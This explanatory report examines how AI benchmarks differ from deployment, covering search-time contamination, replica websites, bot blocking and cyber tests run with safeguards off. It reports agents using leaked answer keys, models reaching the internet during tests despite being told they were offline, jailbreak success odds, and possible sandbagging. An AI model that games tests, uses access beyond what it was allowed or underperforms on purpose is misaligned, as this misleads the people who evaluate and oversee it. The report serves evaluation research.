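Even 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Evidence on whether a larger corpus makes the task harder is mixed. *A New Role for Relevance* found that a method called RISE-BM25 fell from 77% to 69% when the BrowseComp-Plus corpus grew to a million documents. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) found that the same method improved with a larger corpus for all three models tested, in one case from 75% to 83%. The added documents may have helped BM25 judge which words are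 distinctive, or may have contained useful evidence that nobody had labelled.

The size of the collection seems to matter more when a system has to find every relevant document, such as all the relevant contracts for a lawyer, than when a user wants one fact and can stop at the first good source. In *MExAS* (2026), agents based on OpenAI's Codex missed more of the required documents as the collection grew, on all ten search tasks.

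Another criticism is that testers build small corpora around their questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues instead used ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents assembled to train models. But they kept only questions whose evidence they could verify in ClimbMix, so even in this test an answer is always available.

#### Blocks on supporting pages

A test with a fixed corpus also doesn't account for publishers' blocks, which are more likely to affect questions that draw on many pages than those that need only one. AnswerIndex found that 6.7% of popular sites block OpenAI's search crawler. If each supporting page had the same chance of being blocked, independently of the others, about a third of questions with six supporting documents would lose at least one. Most of those questions would probably still be answerable, because other pages may repeat the lost information and not every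 clue is needed.

### When search finds the test's own answers

Live search can also make a score too high. Many tests are public, and a system that searches for a question may find a page with the answer key. Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured this with three Perplexity agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset.

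Blocking HuggingFace lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, which is at most about half a percentage point across the whole test. This is small, but close competitors on such tests can be only a point or two apart. Access to HuggingFace can also distort comparisons, because agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved its pages.

Medical tests are more exposed because many websites copy exam questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak:

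- search results that point to the test or to sites that host such tests;
- pages that contain the question but not the answer;
- pages that contain both.

Only pages with both helped consistently. Tongyi DeepResearch found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a test drawn from medical entrance exams. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across the tests they studied.

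Leaks can be frequent and still have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search as a whole added two percentage points.

Whether a leak is an error depends on what the test is for. Valyu, a research agent that appears to use curated sources, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed medical database. Finding the source article inflates the score on a test of medical reasoning, but a doctor who asked the same question would want the system to find it.

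#### Banned sites and dated snapshots

Testers try to prevent leaks by blocking sites. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published the list of sites it blocked for Humanity's Last Exam. Such lists are never complete, and leaks can turn up after a score is public. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic later identified 11 BrowseComp answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. It extended the blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

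In the single-agent version of the test, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong. Rerunning the questions is fairer, because a system that found a leaked answer might have solved the problem without it.

HuggingFace hosts answer keys, but also models and software that a user might legitimately ask about. Banning the whole site could therefore make a score understate how well the system performs in ordinary use, while leaks on other sites still raise the score.

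Evaluators can also limit search to pages published before the test, but date filters are unreliable. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, uses a search service that returns documents as they stood on a fixed date. In one check, a model forecast the outcomes of 150 already resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It did about as well as the market when using this service, but clearly beat the market when search was filtered only by publication date, because some pages contained later information.

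Four of 600 audited search sessions using the snapshot returned content that was too new or impossible to date. The search ranking also slightly favored papers and software that became prominent after the cutoff. A snapshot still prevents leaks better than a list of known sites, but it excludes recent pages that ordinary users could read.

### What supplied documents are good for

Supplied documents and fixed corpora make a test repeatable. Web pages change, and search companies can alter their rankings without notice, so a system's score on the live web can change even if the system hasn't. A fixed corpus also gives every model the same sources, while on the live web one developer may have a licence that its competitors lack. Comparing scores across the conditions, as with GPT-4.1, also helps developers decide whether to work on search or reading.

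The main objection is that the tester has already done the hard part, which is finding the right documents. Retrieval caused most of the chatbots' errors in the Stanford test on BBC stories, and a test with supplied documents would have missed those errors. It would also miss how a system behaves when it finds nothing. Every question in BrowseComp-Plus has an answer in the corpus, so the test can't measure whether a system recognizes that the available documents don't contain one. Ordinary users need systems to recognize this whenever a block or a poor search keeps the system from reaching the right page.

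Some deployments resemble these tests. When a user uploads a contract and asks about its notice period, they have supplied the gold document. Test results should transfer fairly well if the user has uploaded the right contract and it is about as long and complicated as the test documents.

A firm that runs an assistant on its own archive is close to the fixed-corpus condition, because it controls the documents and the search tool, and no publisher can block access. *Follow the Entities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which imitates such an archive. On one group of questions, the model retrieved 89.7% of the gold documents and answered 89.1% of the questions correctly. With a map of the archive prepared in advance, the figures rose to 95.4% and 94.8%. These scores are a much better guide to a company's internal assistant than to a chatbot that searches the web.

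Real archives are often less tidy than test collections. They can contain old drafts and contradictory versions of a policy, and different employees may have permission to see different files. If the test archive includes only approved documents, the score applies to a firm that maintains its archive equally well. A firm that doesn't could get worse answers from the same model, even though its assistant can open every page it tries.

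## Web agents tested on replica sites or only on sites that admit them

GPT-5 completed 48.3% of a set of tedious web tasks on replica sites, but 31.4% of similar tasks on real ones. The real sites sometimes blocked the agents, but the tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from blocked access.

Testers can keep bot checks out of a test by building replicas of websites, or by using real sites and dropping the ones that block the agent. Both methods make it easier to compare agents' skill, but they can overstate what an agent will get done for an ordinary user, who still needs it to work on the sites that the test left out.

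### Why testers build replica sites

WebArena is the standard example. Its testers run 812 tasks on five sites that they host themselves, including a shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit and a map. These sites stay the same from one test to the next.

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses four of the five sites for 532 new tasks that require an agent to collect and remember a lot of information. One task is to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. On a real forum, the correct total could change while the agent was counting.

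Replicas also let testers check both what an agent did and what it reported. In WebArena, a program can inspect the site afterwards to check whether the agent posted a message or changed a setting. On a real shopping site, testers would have to pay for any orders the agent placed and then cancel them.

MiniWeb, a newer set of 65 replica sites, makes this checking easier. Its server records every request and stores each session's changes separately (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026, *Back to Basics*), so many agents can work at the same time from the same starting point.

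Replica sites raise agents' scores by leaving out bot checks, but they also have faults that lower scores. WebArena's map stopped returning search results for locations in April 2025. Miyai and colleagues also estimate that about 20% of the tasks on WebArena's other sites have wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or unreliable scoring, so even a perfect agent would score only about 80%.

A replica can be less accessible than the real web. Miyai and colleagues tried to test Operator, OpenAI's web agent, but it would not connect to WebArena's replica sites because it could not establish a secure connection.

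### What a replica spares the agent

An agent on a replica site can avoid many of the difficulties that it would meet on a commercial site:

- Bot checks, rate limits and, often, logging in. MiniWeb's designers set the login state separately for each task, and any security codes arrive in a simulated mailbox that the agent can open.
- Real payments and other lasting consequences. A wrong order costs nothing, and the testers can undo it.
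- Changing content. Prices, stock and reviews stay the same during the task.
- Regional differences. A real site may show a cookie notice in the European Union, or a different home page in another country.
- Awkward page designs. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, note that replicas often lack the complicated date pickers, pop-ups and endlessly scrolling pages that are common on real sites.
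- Finding its way around. Miyai and colleagues gave their agents written tips for each replica, such as where to find past orders. Few users would write such instructions for their own agent.

Some replicas restore part of this difficulty. Twenty-six steps in MiniWeb's tasks require the agent to log in. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, with pop-up advertisements in some of the modern designs. Agents that worked from screenshots were sensitive to design changes, and agents that read the page as text became less reliable on other designs after training on only one. An agent that scores well on a replica shop may therefore do worse on the same shop after a redesign.

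### The same kind of task on real sites

To see how well their results held on the real web, Miyai and colleagues wrote 70 similar tasks for real sites and tested three models on them.

| Model | 532 replica tasks | 70 real-site tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 points |

The two better models did clearly worse on real sites than on replicas. With only 70 tasks, GPT-5's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 22% to 43%, but even 43% is below its replica score.

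Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites blocked the agents' actions for security reasons, and that the content changed often, which made answers hard to verify. They do not say how many of the 70 tasks failed because of a block, so readers can't separate failures caused by lost access from failures with other causes.

The tasks are one such cause. Miyai and colleagues did not run the same 532 tasks on real versions of the same sites, and the 70 new tasks may have been harder for other reasons. If the agents had no tips for the real sites, that would also have lowered their scores.

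GPT-4o's result is another reason to doubt that blocks explain the whole gap. Blocks stop strong and weak models alike, so on their own they should lower every model's score by about the same proportion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each kept about two-thirds of their replica score. At that rate, GPT-4o would have completed one or two of the 70 real-site tasks, but it completed four. These counts are too small to rule out chance, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o did worse on real sites.

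MiniWeb's results show how much the choice of tasks affects an agent's score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, completed 38.7% of the tasks on a group of MiniWeb's replica sites. On two tests that use real sites, it scored higher in WebVoyager (45.5%) and much lower in Online-Mind2Web (17.9%). The live scores differed this much even though, for both tests, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had removed the sites that blocked their agents.

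Replica tests seem better at ranking agents than at predicting their success rates. The three models in the table ranked in the same order on replicas and real sites. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained part of an agent on MiniWeb, its score rose from 45.2% to 58.1% on MiniWeb sites it had not trained on, and from 21.8% to 33.9% on Online-Mind2Web.

Improvement on a replica doesn't always transfer to live sites, though. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also gave the same training to a simpler agent with no separate planning component. Its success rate at single actions, such as setting a filter, rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on unfamiliar replica sites, but its score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 17.9% to 8.6%. That score probably fell mainly because the agent had practised mostly single actions, not because of access. The agent often stopped before it finished a longer task, and its score on MiniWeb's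 full tasks barely changed.

The models in WebChoreArena's comparison are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better on both kinds of site. But even a better agent can't use a site that refuses all agents. As agents improve, blocks will likely cause a larger share of the remaining failures, which will make replica scores a worse guide to ordinary use.

### How live tests treat bot checks

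Testers who use real sites have to decide how to score a task when the agent meets a bot check. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven published results on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. For three of the results, from versions of the agents Wilbur and Agent-E, the testers counted a bot check as a failure. Akkil and colleagues could not find out how testers had treated them in the other eight.

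WebVoyager was meant to exclude sites that use CAPTCHAs, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show them. The same tasks can therefore be harder today than when the test was new.

Testers also disagree about which tasks to drop. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible and reported 89% on the other 588. Akkil and colleagues judged that many of the 55 were merely difficult. If the agent had failed all of them, its score on the full test would have been 81.4%. One version of Agent-E had a reported score of 81.2% on all 643 tasks, with bot checks counted as failures. The two teams also scored their agents differently, but the dropped tasks alone could account for nearly all of Browser Use's lead.

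Akkil and colleagues propose common rules in Emergence WebVoyager, a revised test of 535 tasks. A person may help the agent with a CAPTCHA if the task depends on the site that shows it. Testers may repeat a task after a bot check, a rate limit or an outage, but not after the agent's own mistake. The agent fails if it gets the answer anywhere other than the site named in the instructions.

These rules help the agent with bot checks but are stricter about substitutes. They suit a user who is watching the agent and can step in, or a company that allows its agent to use only certain sites. They are much less suited to an unattended agent, because nobody is there to solve the CAPTCHA. They may also fail an agent whose user would have been happy with the same recipe from another website.

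Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Bot checks probably don't explain the drop, since the rules allowed human help with them. Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and two reviewers judged each result by hand. Operator's score ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so the average depends heavily on which sites are tested.

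Other testers leave out closed sites from the start. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, chose 139 popular websites, then excluded those that block automated visitors or require a login, which left 108. They did not want to confuse an agent's lack of skill with its being blocked. This is a sound reason for a test of skill, but the exclusion removed 22% of the sites they had chosen.

The loss is greater for tasks that need several sites, and CAP's tasks involve three on average. Three sites picked at random from the 139 would all be among the 108 about 47% of the time. Users would have less difficulty than this rough figure implies, because they can log in to their own accounts and often choose a different site. Still, many three-site tasks would probably involve at least one site of a kind that CAP doesn't test.

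### Removing the sites that block an agent

Pham-Dinh and colleagues give an unusually full account of which sites they removed from Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real sites. They ran all the tasks twice, with two versions of one of their agents, and removed a site if at least half the attempts on it ended with the agent reporting a bot check or a refusal. They didn't count CAPTCHAs on login or sign-up pages, because a task might not need an account.

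Nine sites with a total of 20 tasks met this rule: Google Shopping, Drugs.com, Target, BoardGameGeek, CVS, Kaggle, SourceForge, Uniqlo and Phys.org. On the remaining sites, only 5 of 560 attempts ended at a bot check or refusal.

An agent that scores 50% on the 280 remaining tasks has completed 140 of them. Its score on the full test would be 140 out of 300, or 46.7%, if it failed all 20 removed tasks, and would stay at 50% if it completed half of them.

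Pham-Dinh and colleagues measured the effect of removing tasks for one agent, which scored 26.1% on the remaining 280 tasks and 25.7% on all 300. It therefore completed about four of the 20 removed tasks, so the sites were not completely closed. On Drugs.com, 7 of the 16 attempts did not end at a bot check or refusal. Counting every removed task as a failure would have understated the agent's score on all 300 tasks as 24.3%.

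The effect was larger on WebVoyager, where the researchers cut the 643 tasks to 536. The same agent scored 69.2% on the reduced set and 60.3% on the full one. Blocking explains only part of this difference, because the 107 removed tasks include 48 that earlier researchers had judged impossible and 16 with outdated wording. The other 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, where 93% of attempts ended at a bot check. If only those 43 tasks were restored and the agent failed them all, its score would be about 64%.

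#### When removal is fair

Removing blocked sites is fair when a test compares agents or training methods and all of them face the same remaining tasks, because a site that blocks every version of an agent can't show which version is better. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used one fixed list for all their comparisons and did not choose tasks according to whether an agent had solved them. They warn that their scores are not comparable with scores on the full tests.

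Comparisons between developers are less fair if each removes different tasks. A developer that drops tasks on sites its agent could not open will get a higher score than a competitor that counts those tasks as failures.

If readers take the score as a success rate for ordinary use, removing the sites that refuse agents hides failures that users would meet. The nine removed sites are not a random sample of the web. They include Google Shopping, Target, CVS and Uniqlo, so the reduced test covers less shopping, one of the main jobs that companies offer agents for. Someone who wants an agent to buy clothes or medicine needs to know that these sites refuse agents.

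The refusals in a test may also differ from those a particular user gets. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that bot checks became more common as they sent more requests from one network address. A research team that runs hundreds of tasks could therefore meet more checks than a person who asks an agent to do one errand. The best solution is to publish scores both with and without the blocked sites, and to list the sites and the date.

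### How often sites refuse automated browsers

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) measured how often websites turn away agents that operate a browser, which surveys of robots.txt cannot show. Between July and October 2026, the study compared two AI agents with scripted browsers, which follow links by a fixed rule, on 2,000 popular sites. It counted a page as denied if the server answered the request with a 403 error or with 429, "Too Many Requests".

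Most home pages were open to both the scripted browsers and the AI agents. The scripted browsers failed to open 6.0–8.1% of them, and the AI agents failed to open 5.3–8.1%. The home pages of 86% of the sites never denied access to any browser or agent.

The differences appeared beyond the home page. A scripted version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, met denials on 0.2% of home pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages, on sites where it visited at least six pages. A tester who checks only the home page could therefore wrongly conclude that a site admits an automated browser.

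Much of the blocking was on sites that use Cloudflare. The scripted Chromium browser was denied access to 21.6% of internal pages served through Cloudflare, compared with 4.3% of other internal pages. These rates do not apply to AI agents in general, since the two AI agents were denied access to only 0.5–1.0% of the internal pages served through Cloudflare.

Sakib and colleagues also asked 26 people to browse some of the same sites. On internal pages that both groups visited, sites denied access to people at most 0.4% of the time and never to the AI agents. On shared home pages, the rates were 3.0% for people and 3.5% for agents. Some denials therefore have nothing to do with AI, and attributing every denial to the use of an agent will slightly overstate how often agents are blocked for being agents.

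These low rates seem to conflict with Miyai and colleagues' report that many real sites block agents, but the two studies gave agents different tasks. Sakib and colleagues told theirs to look at up to ten public pages on each site, without logging in. They did not test whether a shop would let an agent place an order or an airline would let it change a booking, and sites have more reason to check for bots at those points.

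Sakib and colleagues also missed some blocking on the pages they did cover, because they did not count a page as denied if it showed a CAPTCHA or refusal message without sending a 403 or 429 error. Both agents ran on the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the results could differ for commercial agents that sites already recognize.

These results suggest that removing blocked sites changes the score by a few points at most on tests where agents only read public pages. They are much weaker evidence about tests that involve accounts and payments.

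### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A site can also sue to keep an agent out. Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's computer, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued.

On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which applies while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by using its Comet browser to enter users' accounts with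 their permission but without Amazon's.

The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the central finding that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. The judges treated the assistant as a tool. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

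Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, which had returned the case to the lower court (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so it did not settle the case.

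The August ruling took away one of Amazon's legal remedies, but it did not give every agent a right to use every site or order Amazon to let Comet in. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. It could presumably act against customers who break those terms, or refuse requests that it recognizes as coming from an agent.

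The judges also relied on how Comet works. The user's browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. A court might treat an agent differently if it ran in its developer's data center and logged in to Amazon from there. Two agents with the same score on a replica shop could therefore have different legal positions on the real site.

If the March order had taken effect, Comet's users would have lost its help on Amazon, although the agent would have been as capable as before. Its score on a replica site would not have changed. Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks, with 35 for most sites, so losing one of those sites would lower an agent's score by up to 6.5 percentage points. But a user who wanted the agent only for shopping on Amazon would have no use for it if it were blocked there.

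#### How agents identify themselves

To admit some agents and refuse others, a site must be able to tell them apart. The names crawlers use to identify themselves are easy to copy, and an agent like Comet is hard to recognize because much of its traffic resembles the user's own.

Digital signatures are a more reliable form of identification. In Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, an agent signs its requests with a secret key. The site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. A valid signature shows which operator's agent sent the request, and another program can't forge it without the secret key.

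A site can still refuse an agent that identifies itself with a signature. A shop could use signatures to admit agents from companies it has contracts with, and to block a competitor's agent more accurately than before. Identification could increase an agent's access to some sites and reduce it on others, depending on agreements that a test of skill doesn't measure. Testers who use real sites should report whether their agent identified itself and whether its operator had agreements with those sites, because an agent without such agreements could score differently on the same tasks.

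## Capability tests that give a model more than users get

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, and no security team was defending the network. The result is strong evidence of the model's capability, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could use it to break into a company's network.

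Evaluators deliberately give models extra access when testing for dangerous abilities. They mainly want to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and a failure is reassuring only if the model had every reasonable chance to succeed. Even then, later users may have better tools, more time, or accounts and data that the evaluators didn't provide.

### Why testers give a model extra help

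If a model refuses to carry out a cyberattack, its developer doesn't learn whether the model could carry one out. Someone may later find a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets past the refusal. The developer therefore tests a version that doesn't refuse, and gives it good tools and plenty of computing time.

If a model fails even with the extra access it gets in testing, a less well-equipped user is unlikely to succeed with the public version. If certain assumptions hold, the test result is then an upper bound on users' success rate. A success in the test is harder to generalize to users, because the safeguards on the public version might stop most of them.

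The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, switches off developers' filters to measure the most a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had also allowed internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. The institute adds that the public does not get models under these conditions.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities relies on similar reasoning. It rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. Under that standard, uncertainty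 counts against the model, so its failure on a weak test is of little use to the developer.

### When a failure is good evidence

The upper bound holds only if testers get at least as much out of the model as determined users could get later. This is hard to guarantee. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, but attackers can keep trying for as long as they have access to a model, and the tools they use with it will improve.

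Limited computing time is one reason a test can understate what a model can do. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated attack called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) each time. Its progress was still increasing with more tokens at that limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it. The score therefore depended on the token limit as well as on the model.

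A result can also become outdated when the developer changes the model. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower, so treating its result as an upper bound for Mythos Preview would have underestimated the version that partners used.

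The institute had warned against reading too much into the failure. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment. In a test with many steps, a model can fail early and never reach the part testers care about most. Starting some attempts at a later step would help testers measure that part.

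The number of attempts matters too. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. Office work requires a model to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker may need only one success. Even with a 10% success rate, an attacker who could try 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody responded to the failures.

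Removing the developer's filters may not remove every refusal. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI in cyberattacks by the consultancy Booz Allen, ranks models by their attacking ability. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that one model in the tests declined a task on the grounds that it had no login credentials, while a related model tuned for cyber work carried it out. Testers who had tried only the first model could have mistaken its refusal for inability. A model that deliberately underperformed would cause the same error and be harder to detect.

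Finally, the test must not be harder than the real task. In Booz Allen's tests, every model scored near the maximum against a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of widely used software. A model that fails to find a planted flaw will probably struggle with real ones, but if it succeeds, testers still know little about how it would do against real software.

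### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute planted a weak route in its earlier simulated networks for models to find. It deliberately built its hardest network, Zero Energy, without one, so a model had to find its own way through, as the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

The network imitates the office systems of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

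| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Even the typical run cost far less than hiring skilled people to attack a network for several days.

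Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions. The main uncertainty is how far those conditions resemble a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several differences, which don't all make the test easier:

| Condition in the test | Someone using the public model against a real company | Likely effect on the test score |
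|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The model refuses or limits help with attacks | Higher |
| Some access to internal systems at the start | The attacker usually has to break in first | Higher |
| Automated defences but no security team | Staff may notice the attack and respond | Higher |
| No internet access | The attacker can look things up and download tools | Lower |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | There are more ways in, but also more to search | Unclear |

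The missing security team is probably the most important difference for a well-defended company. The test can't show whether the model would avoid detection, keep its access after someone noticed it, or do real damage. In its April evaluation, the institute made the same point about The Last Ones, which had even fewer defences and no penalty for setting off alarms, and concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

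A separate test suggests that avoiding detection could be an obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on short network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored only 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for the older model. These tasks are much shorter than an attack on a whole network, but the scores indicate that the ability to break in has improved faster than the ability to stay hidden.

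Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two organizations tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but the models started with some internal access and faced no human defenders. Irregular's finding is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra could break into any well-protected company.

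RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests cost more and are more complex. A good test with defenders would also support the upper-bound argument. If a model without safeguards repeatedly failed against competent defenders, a customer using the restricted version would have little chance against similar defenders.

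The institute says Zero Energy's results are "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much in this environment and, it believes, probably more. Although the test was permissive, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't set an upper bound on its abilities either, because it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Access granted by mistake

In Zero Energy, a setup error let the models reach more of the company's systems at the start than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials, but the institute says they effectively began like an attacker who was already inside the network. In the next version, it plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately.

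Testers can also be wrong about whether a model is online. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cyber tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

Anyone who used the written description of those tests to interpret the scores would have been wrong about the models' access. Such an error can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of tests that had internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. Testers can adjust for extra access they know about, but an undetected error affects both the score and any estimate based on that score.

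The institute had a similar incident in July 2026, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had granted internet access deliberately in that case. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks quickly enough as models improved, and said it would now require a reason for granting internet access in each test. It ran Zero Energy offline.

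Keeping a model offline protects outsiders, but it makes a failed test less informative because real attackers have internet access. Controlled access to selected tools and documents might be a reasonable compromise. The institute is building finer controls of this kind into its simulated networks.

### The same models with safeguards on

Testers would ideally measure how much protection safeguards provide by running the same attack with and without them. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra allow only a rougher comparison, because the results with safeguards on and off come from different tasks.

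With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI reports that with the model's own safeguards on, it refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Getting an answer to one request is much easier than completing an attack, which can take thousands of actions, so the 8.5% figure does not mean that 8.5% of attackers would succeed. But people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past a refusal, eight attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because one good jailbreak may work many times and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account.

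OpenAI tries to make repeated attempts harder. In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and safety, OpenAI says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. An attacker with a flagged account would therefore face stricter deployment conditions than one with a new account.

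According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals, but still monitors their use. A test with the safeguards off is a better guide to what these specialists could do than to what the public could do. If someone stole an approved account, a risk estimate based on the public version's refusal rate would be too low.

Anthropic's September assessment comes closer to a direct comparison. It checked whether current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth, all of which occurred in tests run without those safeguards. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that check autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. This comparison is useful because the model's actions are the same in both conditions, but it can't show whether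 the model or its user would have found another approach after the first refusal.

#### Models that anyone can download

A test without safeguards is much closer to deployment conditions for an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, because filters on the developer's servers can't cover a copy running on someone else's computer.

UK and US government testers ran one such model, Kimi K3, on a simulated network with a planted route and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The US models were more capable, but their developers can restrict what the public does with them, so these scores alone are a poor guide to which model poses the greater risk. Kimi K3's score still depends on the test's weak defences, and removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy would not weaken the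 defences of a real network.

### OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Testers also grant extra access in tests of general ability, where the aim is usually to learn what a new system can achieve. A well-known example is the score that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model got in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

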